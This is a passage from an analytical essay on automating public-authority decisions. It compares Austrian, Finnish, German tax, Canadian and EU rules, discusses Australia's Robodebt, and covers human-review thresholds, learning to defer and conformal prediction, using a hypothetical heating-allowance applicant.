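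The government relied on these judgments for a new section 18a, which would allow fully automated written decisions without anyone's approval. Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen* to the bill of June 2026 classify decisions by the last step, much as Finnish law does. A decision counts as fully automated if a program generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. This is so even if officials carry out spot checks or an official started the process by typing in data. If an official thoroughly examines a generated draft and then confirms it, the old approval rule still applies.

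The Austrian Parliament's bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, lets the highest authority in each field name by ordinance the matters that a program may decide. Where it has not done so, the authority that handles the cases may name them. For a municipality's own affairs the highest authority can be the municipal council, so an Austrian town could open its own heating allowance to automation. The matter must be suitable in view of the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology. The system must be tested, and the test documented, before its first use. The authority must be able to trace sufficiently how the system works, intervene in the process and check the results continuously, so it can override the system's decisions but does not have to approve them.

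Under the Austrian rule, anyone who receives an automated decision may object within two weeks without giving reasons. The objection cancels the decision, and an official must then make the new one. This is a stronger remedy than Finland's, where a request leaves the decision standing until the authority changes it, but the time limit is only about half as long. It is also awkward for partial awards. If an Austrian town automatically granted Lind 300 euros and she objected because she wanted 400, she would lose the 300 until an official decided again.

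The March draft would also have let a party refuse automation, either in the application or within a week of learning about the proceedings, and an official would then have handled the case. The June bill drops this protection. It gives an authority two months to annul or change any automated decision on its own initiative, with as much regard as possible for rights that people have already acquired. The March draft had proposed either six months for unlawful decisions or three months for any decision.

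Both chambers of parliament approved the amendment. The Nationalrat, the lower house, passed it on 23 September 2026 (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026), and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, followed on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). Under the bill, the changes take effect at the end of the day on which the government promulgates them. In committee, the opposition asked for improvements but did not reject the idea in principle (APA-OTS, *KI in der Verwaltung*, 2026). The opposition parties in the Bundesrat later voted against the amendment.

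In the debate, Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, mentioned fee notices and general subsidies as uses. Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat member of the governing coalition, said the aim was not to have AI work out the facts of a case independently. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens replied that the authorities, not parliament, would decide where to use automation. Veit Dengler, an independent member, wanted the law to separate conventional automation from generative AI. The bill's wording supports the critics, because nothing in it confines section 18a to fees and subsidies or to fixed rules.

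### A provision marked up

Whether a case may be processed automatically depends on each condition in the law, so an authority has to check them one at a time. Section 50 of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act is a short example that mixes all three kinds of condition. It allows an authority to revoke its own incorrect decision and decide again. One ground is new information that may significantly affect the decision, and on this ground the authority may change the decision only in the person's favour. Under Section 52, the authority must act, or the person must apply, within five years.

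Suppose the town refused Mr Salo an allowance in November because his household's income was recorded as 24,900 euros. In March the tax office corrects the figure to 23,600, and the town's program detects the new entry in the register. Salo has not asked for anything, so the town would be acting on its own initiative.

| Condition in the provision | Kind | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than five years have passed since the decision | Rule | The program, by comparing two dates |
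| New information has become available | Rule, if the town counts only changed register entries | The program, by comparing the old entry with the new one |
| The information may significantly affect the decision | Margin of assessment | An official |
| The change is to the person's advantage | Rule, where only money is at stake | The program, by comparing two amounts |
| The authority "may" revoke the decision and decide again | Discretion | An official |

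The program can check the date, find the changed figure and calculate that Salo would now receive 400 euros instead of nothing. It must then stop until an official decides whether the new figure may significantly affect the decision and whether the town will reopen the case. Once the official has answered both questions, the program can issue the new decision under the Finnish rule, because a person has assessed the parts that needed it. The program can do all the calculations before it stops, so that the official sees the old amount, the new amount and the two open questions on one screen.

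In Germany, a provision with the same wording would exclude the whole decision from section 35a, even though three of its five conditions are rules. In Sweden, the general act would not require the stop. In Austria, it would depend on whether an ordinance covered the matter and whether the matter was suitable.

The other grounds in section 50 need more judgement. They include a "clearly incorrect or incomplete" investigation and a "manifestly incorrect" application of the law. On these grounds, the authority can also change a decision to the person's disadvantage, but only if the person consents, or if the error is obvious and the person's own conduct caused it. A program that checked only for a consent form would handle the ordinary case correctly but miss the exception, which requires assessing both the error and the person's conduct.

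The word "may" sometimes gives an authority a real choice, and sometimes only a power that it must use once the conditions are met. If the town reopened a hundred cases like Salo's but not his, it would struggle to explain why. A lawyer therefore has to do the marking, because a search for words such as "may" and "significant" can find candidates but not classify them.

### Can an authority exercise discretion in advance?

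A programmer at the town might ask why Salo's case has to stop. A correction that brings the income below the limit always changes the result, and the town presumably wants to reopen every such case. It could write this down once as a rule for the program to apply.

The notes to Austria's March draft support this reasoning. They state that neither discretion nor a margin of assessment rules out full automation from the start. Citing Austrian legal scholars, they explain that a program can exercise discretion if the administration can set out beforehand how that discretion will be used, for instance in ordinances or internal instructions. For decisions with a simple structure, officials could work out the typical cases in advance and base the program on them.

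This view has much in its favor. Authorities already give their officials guidelines, partly so that applicants in the same position get the same answer whichever official handles their file. A program at least applies its guideline every time, and the authority can publish that guideline. The 1980 judgment is also consistent with this view, since an authority that approves a program whose results all follow from the input has expressed its will about every result. Human discretion may also be less individual than its defenders suppose. If Berg has 60 files and a table of recommended percentages, he will mostly use the table.

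The opposing argument is that a legislature gives an authority discretion so that the authority will consider the person concerned. If the legislature had wanted the same result in every case, it could have written a rule. An authority that binds itself completely therefore refuses to do what the legislature asked. German law treats the failure to exercise discretion as an error that makes a decision unlawful, even if the authority could have reached the same result by exercising it. English law calls this kind of self-binding "fettering" discretion.

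In English law, an authority that handles many applications may adopt a precise rule, provided that it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a company applied for investment grants for gas cylinders that cost about 20 pounds each. The Board refused because it had a rule against grants for items under 25 pounds. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal on that basis.

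On that test, the objection is to a program that can't take account of what an applicant says, rather than to the guideline itself. Berg can put his table aside when Lind tells him something that its author did not foresee. A program with the same table can't do this unless it can pass the case to a person who is free to depart from the table. That option removes much of the legal objection for routine cases, but someone still has to recognise the cases that are not routine. A program can easily detect that an applicant has written something in the free-text box, but deciding whether it is new and relevant requires the judgement that the town was trying to do without. If the program wrongly files an unusual case under "typical", no one will see the mistake unless the applicant complains.

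The argument for fixing discretion in advance also doesn't cover everything the Austrian amendment allows. It works for fixed-rule programs, whose rules contain the authority's choice. According to the notes, machine learning is different because nobody can always trace or predict exactly how such a system reaches a result, and factors outside the law may influence it unnoticed. Under their conditions, the authority must be able to trace the training data, test the system beforehand and, as a rule, prevent it from developing further on its own. A change in the law would require a new approval and another test phase. These conditions may make a model's results acceptable on average, but they don't make its answer in Lind's case a choice the authority made beforehand.

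The digital-rights organisation epicenter.works proposes a similar limit in its open letter to members of parliament, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026). It accepts fully automated decisions in clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow rules, but opposes decisions by large language models without a final human check. As evidence, it cites the Austrian government's AI assistant, "ida", which wrongly described the vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and invented a minister. These chatbot errors do not show how often a model would be wrong when answering a narrow question from register data. The organisation also objects, regardless of error rates, that the law moves a central decision from parliament to the administration by leaving the choice of matters to ordinances.

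The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, accepted that a fully automated decision needs no human approval but insisted that final responsibility must lie with a human, whereas the draft attributed the decision only to "the authority". Human responsibility matters more for discretion than for arithmetic. Anyone can show the error if the program adds up Lind's income wrongly. But if it pays her 300 euros because a guideline sets 75 percent for recently widowed applicants, she needs to be able to find out who chose that figure and ask them to reconsider.

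It also matters whether the discretion is used for or against the applicant. If the town decides in advance to reopen every case in which a corrected income falls below the limit, Salo gains, the only loss is to the budget, and an official's review would add only delay. In Finland, the town could argue that this commitment leaves nothing to consider case by case, although a court might not agree that an authority can give up the discretion conferred by the word "may" in this way. German law would not allow full automation under section 35a even for Salo, unless the discretion had narrowed to a single lawful outcome. That seems unnecessarily strict for full awards. The strictness is justified for refusals and reduced awards, because people who apply for hardship payments are often in circumstances that the author of a guideline did not foresee.

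## Rules that send a case out of automatic processing

An authority writes routing rules to catch cases such as a tax return with a doubtful deduction or an application with a missing page. It can read the law to find where its program must stop for a judgement, but not to identify these cases. German tax offices have used routing rules on income tax returns for more than fifteen years. The limits in section 35a of the general procedure act do not bind these offices, because tax has its own procedure act, the Abgabenordnung (AO).

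### A German tax return, step by step

Suppose Ms Lind lived in Germany and filed a return for the year in which her husband died.

1. She sends the return electronically. Her employer and her health insurer have already sent the tax office their own figures.
2. A program called the risk management system checks the return for signs that the state might lose tax. Typical signs are items that a taxpayer declares for the first time and figures that differ greatly from last year's, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by a state audit office.
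3. Lind claims her husband's funeral costs, which she has never done before. The program attaches a note to this item and puts the return in an official's work list.
4. The official deals with the note. Funeral costs count only as far as the estate did not cover them, so she asks Lind what her husband left.
5. The official enters the amount that she accepts. The program then calculates the tax and issues the assessment.

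If the program finds nothing to check, it calculates the tax without any official seeing what the return contains. If it does produce notes, officials should in principle deal only with those, so the whole return is not escalated. This saves staff time. Berlin's Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, in *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), explains that the legislature wanted automated processing in 2016 because tax offices were running short of staff.

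An official who looks only at the notes depends on the data behind them. PwC's *Keine Berichtigung des bestandskräftigen Einkommensteuerbescheids bei fehlender Erfassung* describes a man who had declared 128,641 euros from self-employment on a paper form. The tax office overlooked that page when it scanned the return, so the program never received the figure. The program still produced several notes, including one about a spouse's income of less than 4,200 euros, and the filter sent the case to a person. The office dealt with the notes without checking the scanned data against the paper, which would have shown the missing income, and issued an assessment that left it out. The assessment was final by the time the office wanted to correct it, and the Federal Fiscal Court ruled in 2020 that the office could not reopen it because the error was more than a mechanical slip.

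### What the law requires of the filter

Section 155(4) AO, which Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung* reproduces, lets tax offices issue, correct and revoke assessments entirely by machine, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The only reason it names is an entry the taxpayer makes in a special field of the return, but the words "in particular" show that there can be others. In practice, most of the others come from the tax administration's own filter.

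The section also settles two questions that were controversial in Austria. It treats the authority's will as complete when the machine finishes processing. It also expressly allows discretion to be exercised in advance, by letting the program attach ancillary provisions to an assessment if the finance ministry or a state's highest tax authority has ordered this in a general instruction.

Section 88(5) AO sets minimum requirements for the filter because the administration writes it itself. The filter must select enough cases at random for a full examination by an official. Officials must examine whatever the filter flags and be able to select other cases for full examination themselves. The administration must also check regularly whether the system achieves its purpose.

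Random selection is the only one of these requirements that can uncover kinds of error nobody has thought of. Suppose a filter passes 10,000 returns without a note. Officials fully examine 200 of them, chosen at random, and find serious errors in six. The best estimate is that 3 percent of the passed returns, or about 300, contain such errors, though with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.4 percent. Without the sample, the tax office would know only about errors in the returns the filter flagged, and could not tell a good filter from one that misses most problems. Random checks also prevent taxpayers who have guessed the filter's thresholds from being sure they will escape attention. When a case is selected at random, as Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz points out, the official may not limit the examination to the program's notes. The law does not say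 how many cases are "sufficient".

Section 88(5) also forbids publishing details of the filter if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This is reasonable, because many taxpayers would claim 990 euros if they knew the threshold was 1,000. But it also prevents taxpayers from finding out why an official is examining them, and researchers from testing whether the filter burdens some groups more than others. The state audit offices can examine the filter, so their reports are among the few public accounts of how it works.

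### The taxpayer's own trigger

The filter is designed to find lost tax, so it may not detect that Lind has claimed too little, or that her situation is unusual in a way that favours her. Section 150(7) AO therefore requires any return form that could lead to a fully automated assessment to include a field for information that, in the taxpayer's view, calls for an official. According to Steuerberaterkammer Köln's *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, the national chamber of tax advisers had asked for such a field so that taxpayers and their advisers could prevent fully electronic processing. *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld*, by Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys, likewise describes the field as the taxpayer's means of triggering a manual check.

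The program only has to detect that the field contains text, without understanding it. Lind could write that her husband had died in September and that a figure from his employer looked wrong, and an official would have to read it. Unlike the right to human intervention under the GDPR, the field brings in an official before the decision is made.

However, SteuerGo's *Nachricht ans Finanzamt*, a help page for users of a tax program, warns that a return with such remarks always goes to an official and may take longer. Because anyone can fill in the field, it is also used in ways nobody intended. Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Elektronische Abgabe der Steuererklärung* (2019) records that the states' tax authorities complained to the federal finance ministry in 2019 that tax advisers were using the field for disclaimers of liability, among other things. Such disclaimers can send a return to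 an official even though they give the official nothing to judge.

A language model could now sort the disclaimers from the real concerns in seconds, but then a program would decide whether an official reads what Lind wrote, and she would be entitled only to ask for an official. It would be safer to give advisers a separate field for standard text, where entries do not trigger human review.

### How many returns stay automatic

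German tax offices assessed 12.9 percent of income tax returns fully automatically in 2022, 14.3 percent in 2023 and 16.7 percent in 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a government answer to a parliamentary question. About five in six returns still went to a person in 2024, eight years after the legislature authorised full automation.

The share of returns assessed automatically varies widely by type of taxpayer. In 2025 the German state of Thuringia assessed about 38 percent of employees' returns (202,156) without an official, according to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*. The share was about 12 percent for the self-employed, farmers, landlords and others. The tax office receives employees' wage data from their employers but relies on landlords themselves for information such as repair bills.

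More automation does not reliably shorten the wait. In Baden-Württemberg, the automated share rose from 12.88 to 15.93 percent between 2023 and 2024, while the average processing time fell from 63 to 50 days, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). In Thuringia, employees waited 41.4 days on average in 2025, almost six days longer than the year before, after changes to filing deadlines caused peaks in the workload. These averages combine returns that no official saw with returns that spent weeks in a work list, so they are a poor measure of how long a flag delays a return.

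### The dispute over risk classes

When the tax administration extended its filter to business income in 2010 and 2011, the program could not yet analyse balance sheets, so officials sorted taxpayers into three risk classes based on a forecast of how much tax the state might lose. The routing rule uses this class as an input, so a judgement about a person influences how closely the office examines the following year's return.

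The audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz) examined 2,256 assessments of 594 taxpayers in *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021). Officials had standard criteria for assigning taxpayers to risk classes, such as whether someone files and pays on time, but chose and weighted them as they saw fit. As a result, similar taxpayers were put in different classes and received different scrutiny, which the auditors considered a threat to equal taxation. The state's tax office replied that a forecast necessarily depends on the official's experience, and that strict definitions would defeat the purpose.

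Officials also rarely changed a class. Of the 1,906 assessments in which they should have reviewed it, they changed it in 102, or 5.4 percent. The tax office argued that most people are either trustworthy or not, and stay that way. That may be right, but the office could not show it, because officials did not have to record a review that left the class unchanged. When a class stayed the same, there was no way to tell from the system whether an official had reviewed it. The auditors proposed an electronic confirmation containing just the class and the tax year, but the tax office objected that recording unchanged classes would mean considerably more work.

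The auditors' more basic objection was that the classes work against the purpose of the filter, which is to spare officials from reading whole returns. To classify someone properly, an official has to read the whole return and consider earlier years too. Most businesses have also begun to file their accounts electronically, and the program can check these directly. The tax office answered that machines still could not process some farmers' returns or compare data across several tax numbers.

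Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, went further and called for tax offices to stop using the classes until someone had established whether they were worth the effort. It also criticised how officials handled the cases selected at random. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (June 2025), the ORH's follow-up, reports that the Bavarian finance ministry rejected special quality teams for the random cases in 2022, on the grounds that there was no evidence from other states that they helped. The auditors pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so no comparison could have existed. In November 2024 the ministry reported that it had raised the subject at a conference and in training courses. A proposal to compare the effects of classes 2 and 3 had been approved in March and was being checked for feasibility.

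The ORH concluded that the ministry had "largely" met its concerns, which seems generous. The ministry had described training and a plan for a comparison, but had not reported better handling of the random cases or a result on the classes. If officials examine the random cases superficially, the 3 percent in the example above might really be 6, and the tax office would continue to trust the filter more than it should.

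### Only an official may refuse

Finnish agencies often use a simpler routing rule based on the result instead of the risk. The program may grant a request, but only an official may refuse it. The general Finnish statute doesn't include this rule and allows automated refusals as long as the person can have them reviewed for free. Finland's Legal Register Centre, for instance, tells people that they can have automated negative decisions reviewed.

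Finnish Customs applies the asymmetric rule to most of its decisions. It issued about 13.7 million in 2024, and programs made about 98 percent of them. Programs accept declarations that meet the conditions, but they never impose sanctions. If Customs does not want to accept a declaration, it hears the customer, and an official decides. The rule has two exceptions. A program may refuse a request to invalidate an import declaration before clearance, and it may close a matter when the time limit has expired and the customer has done nothing.

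Since January 2024, Customs has extended the rule to requests for administrative review. A program may grant a request that presents a new claim or new evidence, but an official must issue any decision that rejects the request or departs from it. The general procedure act reserves such reviews for people, so Customs needed an amendment to the Customs Act. Customs argues that a customer whose request is granted in full doesn't need the protection of a human decision-maker. The transport agency Traficom sends every request for review to an official.

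The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) automates decisions with much higher stakes, including citizenship and students' first residence permits. According to Migri, the system decides as soon as the applicant has paid the fee and proved her identity, and either the system or a specialist has found that she meets the legal requirements. Unclear applications go to a specialist, so a failed check does not by itself lead to a refusal.

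For the heating allowance, the asymmetric rule would send Lind's case to an official without anyone first having to recognise it as unusual, which guidelines could not do. Her income is over the limit, so the program cannot grant the allowance and Mr Berg gets the file.

### Air passengers: a person reviews every match

EU law uses a similar rule for security checks on air travellers. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, airlines send their booking data to a national unit, which compares it with police databases and with criteria fixed in advance. Passengers without a match continue their journey. An official must review each match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority, and no authority may base a decision that seriously affects a passenger on the automated processing alone. The EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, also automatically approves applications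 without a hit and sends the others to officials.

The Court of Justice examined the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) and noted that at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be wrong matches. With so many wrong matches, the comparison is useful only because a person reviews the results.

The judges also required member states to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that different officials treat similar matches alike and do not discriminate. Reviewers must document their work, and authorities should prefer the human result where it differs from the machine's. The court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because a reviewer cannot check a match if nobody can tell why the program produced it. That reason applies to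 every escalation point. German tax officials receive a note about a particular item, which gives them more to check than a risk score alone would.

### Canada: the system's impact decides

Canada's federal government sets the level of human involvement for each system rather than for each case. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete a questionnaire before it uses a system. The questionnaire covers matters such as the system's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and whether those effects are reversible. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

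This approach makes a department consider consequences before it builds a system, and it protects people even against harmful decisions that look like approvals. But the same level applies to everyone whose case goes through the system. A heating allowance of 400 euros might well be placed at level II, where the directive would allow an automated refusal for Lind. At level III, an official would also have to decide her neighbour's case, even though it requires no judgment.

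Level III, which requires a human decision, begins just above half of the maximum score. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for precautions, such as testing and consultation, may deduct 15 percent from its impact score. A system that starts at 55 percent would then drop to level II and no longer need a human decision. Precautions make a system safer, but good documentation cannot replace a person who can recognise hardship. The two approaches can work together. Canada's immigration department, for example, uses software to approve the eligibility of routine visitor-visa applicants and leaves refusals to its officers.

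### Robodebt: a trigger becomes a finding

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from a process that had depended on them. The welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients reported with the annual income in their tax records, and treated a difference as a reason to investigate. Officers chose the more promising cases, roughly 20,000 a year, contacted the recipient, and could require employers to supply payslips. They needed payslips because entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, which an annual figure does not show. Officers spread annual income evenly over the year only in limited circumstances.

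After a pilot in 2015, the agency launched an online system in 2016. The program sent recipients a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax figure online. If they did not answer, or could no longer obtain old payslips, the program divided the annual income by 26, treated the result as their income in every fortnight, and then calculated a debt. By late 2016 the agency was sending about as many letters each week as the number of cases officers had previously handled in a year.

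Averaging annual income over fortnights gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses his job, and receives benefits from January to June, when he truthfully reports no income. The program assigns him A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so it wrongly calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 in which he received benefits. The program was more likely to produce a false debt for recipients with stronger grounds for claiming benefits during the low-income part of the year.

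In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court case of Deanna Amato that her debt had no lawful basis, and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2020 it announced it would repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives, and concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

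Averaging was unlawful as the sole proof of a debt, whoever did it, so having an official sign every calculation would not have made the scheme lawful. But officers had previously obtained the evidence that the tax record lacked. The program kept the data match and dropped that step, treating the match as proof of a debt rather than a reason to ask questions. It also left recipients to disprove the result, and treated silence as confirmation. Finnish Customs attaches consequences to silence too, but a customer whose declaration lapses can file a new one, whereas an Australian recipient who missed the letter got a debt.

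### Does the asymmetric rule protect people?

Under an asymmetric rule, Robodebt's program could have closed the cases in which the figures agreed, but an officer would have had to establish each debt. This is a strong argument for the rule, because officials make the decisions in which a mistake would hurt the person most. The rule also gives an authority little reason to automate badly, since a program that fails to recognise valid claims creates work instead of saving it.

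The rule works less well for people who are entitled to the benefit but whom the program cannot approve. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the heating allowance, the program pays 900 the next day, and Berg receives the other 100 files and handles 20 a week. If 60 of those 100 applicants are entitled to money, none of them is wrongly refused, but some wait five weeks in winter. They would have waited even longer if Berg had had to process all 1,000 applications. Migri defends its system on these grounds, since automated approvals leave specialists more time for the remaining cases. This defense holds only as long as the authority keeps the specialists. If the town uses the savings to cut Berg's hours, his applicants will wait longer, while the others are still paid the next day.

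Rules can also flag some groups more often than others. The German filter flags new items and large changes, which are more common in the returns of people who have recently married, divorced, been bereaved or changed jobs. An immigration service that refers unclear applications to staff will refer more from people who write the language poorly. Suppose the town's program flags 50 of 1,000 applicants with steady jobs and 300 of 1,000 with irregular work, and Berg then decides every case correctly. A study of refusals would reveal no problem, although the second group was six times as likely to wait. The same concern was more serious with the British visa tool, which sorted applicants partly by nationality, because its flags also influenced how critically officers read the file. An authority therefore has to record who is flagged and how long they wait, as well as who is refused.

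Approvals can cause harm too. If a program pays an allowance based on an outdated register entry, the town may demand the money back after the recipient has spent it. Finnish Customs reduces this risk by sending officials some of the cases its program could approve, chosen partly at random and partly by risk criteria. An approval can also burden someone other than the applicant, as a building permit can burden a neighbour. Customs generally does not automate decisions that concern other parties.

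A rule against automatic rejection protects people least when there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may order households in a queue for human review but may never reject any. The model has not yet been trained on real data. If the money runs out after the first 500 households, the 501st gets nothing, even if nobody rejected it. Nowak cites a cash programme in Togo that used phone data to select the poorest people and, as deployed, missed 53 percent of those it was meant to reach. When a benefit has a fixed budget, the order of the queue is part of the decision, so a person must be responsible for it too.

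I think the asymmetric rule is the best default for an entitlement such as the heating allowance, provided that flagged applicants can get a provisional payment. If Lind received 200 euros while Berg worked through his files, a mistaken flag would do much less harm, and the town could recover the money in cases he refused.

### Where is the decision in a process with several stages?

Routing rules also make it harder to say whom Article 22 of the GDPR protects. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified five complications with applying the article to processes that combine automated and human stages. All five would arise in the town.

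Automation can be selective. The town may employ enough competent officials overall and still decide the neighbour's case with nobody involved. The average level of human involvement doesn't show whether anyone handled his case, so someone has to apply the test to each applicant. It is also unclear whether the decision is the letter at the end, Berg's finding, or the point at which the program ruled out immediate payment.

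It is also unclear whether an effect has to occur or only has to be possible. The income check can deprive people of 400 euros, but most applicants pass it. If potential effects count, Article 22 covers the check for every applicant. If only actual effects count, the town knows whom it covers only after the program has run. An early stage can also limit the choices left to a later one. If a program removes applications before Berg sees his list, his careful choice among the rest doesn't help the people whose applications were removed. A regulator who concentrates on the last step may overlook an earlier one that mattered more. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could derive clear, fair and consistent rules for such cases.

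The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 partly settled where the decision takes place, since an early score can be the decision if the later one draws strongly on it. It did not cover a flag that only sends a file to an official. Under the asymmetric rule, the neighbour, who got his money, oddly has a clearer right to an explanation than Lind would have if she were refused. His decision was solely automated, so he can invoke the special right to an explanation of its logic. But if Berg refuses Lind after a real review, a person has decided her case, and that right does not clearly extend to the program that flagged her. She would have to argue that the flag was a decision because it significantly affected her, and she would have a good argument if it delayed a heating allowance from November until March.

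## Sending a case to a person when the model is uncertain

A routing rule catches only the cases its author thought of. If the town uses a statistical model to estimate hardship, the probability that comes with each estimate could also trigger a referral. For Ms Lind the model returned 0.62, close enough to even odds that the town might want Mr Berg to look at her file. To use deferral, the town has to decide how low the probability must be before a case goes to him.

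### Chow's rule and the cost of a review

C. K. Chow developed the basic method for machines that read printed characters. In 1957 he let such a machine reject a character instead of identifying it when the character was too unclear, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best rule for doing so. Engineers call this a reject option. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the option is useful only if a rejection is worse than a correct answer but better than an error.

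*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers. If referring a case to a person is considered a fifth as bad as an error, the model outputs "yes" when the estimated probability of "yes" is above 0.8 and "no" when it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between. A town that sends Berg every hardship estimate between 0.3 and 0.7 is therefore implicitly treating a review as 30 percent as bad as a wrong decision.

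Chow's rule treats a rejection as a fixed cost, but officials make mistakes too. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, C the cost of a wrong decision, r the cost of a review, and h the share of reviewed cases that the official gets wrong. If the program decides, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the official decides, the town pays r and still has to expect errors costing hC. Automation is cheaper when

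(1 − p)C < r + hC, which is the same as p > 1 − h − r/C.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 2,000 euros, counting the lost allowance, the appeal and the harm to the household. A review costs 40 euros, and officials get 3 percent of cases wrong. The confidence threshold is then 1 − 0.03 − 40/2,000 = 0.95. At that confidence, an automated decision and a review both cost 100 euros on average. Lind's 0.62 is far below the threshold, so her case goes to Berg. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

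| Assumption | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| Error 2,000 euros, review 40 euros, officials wrong in 3 percent of cases | 0.95 |
| Officials wrong in 10 percent of cases | 0.88 |
| A review costs 100 euros | 0.92 |
| An error costs 400 euros | 0.87 |
| An error costs 20,000 euros | 0.968 |

The threshold never rises above 0.97, however expensive errors become, because beyond that point the model is right more often than the official. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler threshold, 1 − r/C, by assuming that the person is always right. With the town's figures, that threshold would be 0.98, and Berg would receive some cases that he is more likely than the program to get wrong.

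If the town gives Berg less time per file and he makes more mistakes, h rises, which shifts the formula toward more automation. This happens because the formula treats the official's error rate as fixed, although the town can change it. The town also pays for the review, while the applicant bears much of the harm from an error. Choosing C is therefore a policy decision that the authority should make openly.

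A single figure for C also assigns the same cost to wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 2,000 euros and a wrongful payment 400, and Berg is equally likely to make either mistake. Under the same comparison, the program may pay once the applicant is about 78 percent likely to be entitled, but may refuse only if that likelihood is below about 3 percent. The rule that only an official may refuse roughly approximates this result in a simpler form.

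### Learning to defer

The formula uses one error rate for all cases, but Berg may be good at judging family circumstances and poor at reading business accounts. A method called learning to defer allows for this by training the model and the rule for handing over cases together. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe the standard method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*.

To use this method, the town would collect past applications and record the facts, the right answer and the official's answer for each one. It would then train a model with three possible outputs: "hardship", "no hardship" and "hand over". The training rewards a high score for the right answer, and also a high score for "hand over" whenever the official was right. Once trained, the program hands over a case if "hand over" has the highest score.

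In its ideal form, this rule sends a case to the official when he is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. If the model is 90 percent sure but Berg gets 98 percent of such cases right, the case goes to him. If the model is 60 percent sure but Berg gets 55 percent of such cases right, the program keeps it. A confidence threshold of 0.8, for example, would instead leave the first case with the program and send the second to Berg.

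An authority rarely has the data for this, because its record of the right answer is usually the official's own decision. If the town trained the model on Berg's decisions as the correct answers, he would appear never to be wrong, and the standard method would send him every case. The town would need a second panel to decide a sample of cases again, or the results of appeals, which cover only people who complained. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover missing answers, changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability, all of which a town hall has to expect.

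Mou and colleagues address officials whose reliability changes during the day. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. Their method takes the person's recent record of correct answers into account when deciding whether to hand over a case. In a test on chest X-rays, it raised a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to about 0.837. But the researchers simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real office could be much smaller.

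If a public authority adopts this refinement, whether a person reads Lind's file could depend on the time of day, because the program keeps more cases when the official is tired. This problem does not arise in image labelling. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the record of correct answers to monitor staff, and want it used only to decide whether to hand over a case.

Learning to defer also assigns each decision to either the model or the official. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that this can fall short even if the program always picks whichever is right, because each may have only part of the information. The model might have Lind's register data while Berg has Lind's account of the past year. A hand-over should therefore give Berg the facts the program collected as well as Lind's application.

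### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no record of how well officials perform. It works out which answers remain plausible and hands over the case unless exactly one does. The town could apply it like this:

1. It sets aside 999 decided applications that it did not use to train the model.
2. For each one, it calculates how strange the right answer looked to the model, as one minus the probability that the model gave it.
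3. It sorts these scores and takes the 950th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.70.
4. For a new application, the program keeps every answer with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.
5. If one answer is left, the program continues. Otherwise the case goes to Berg.

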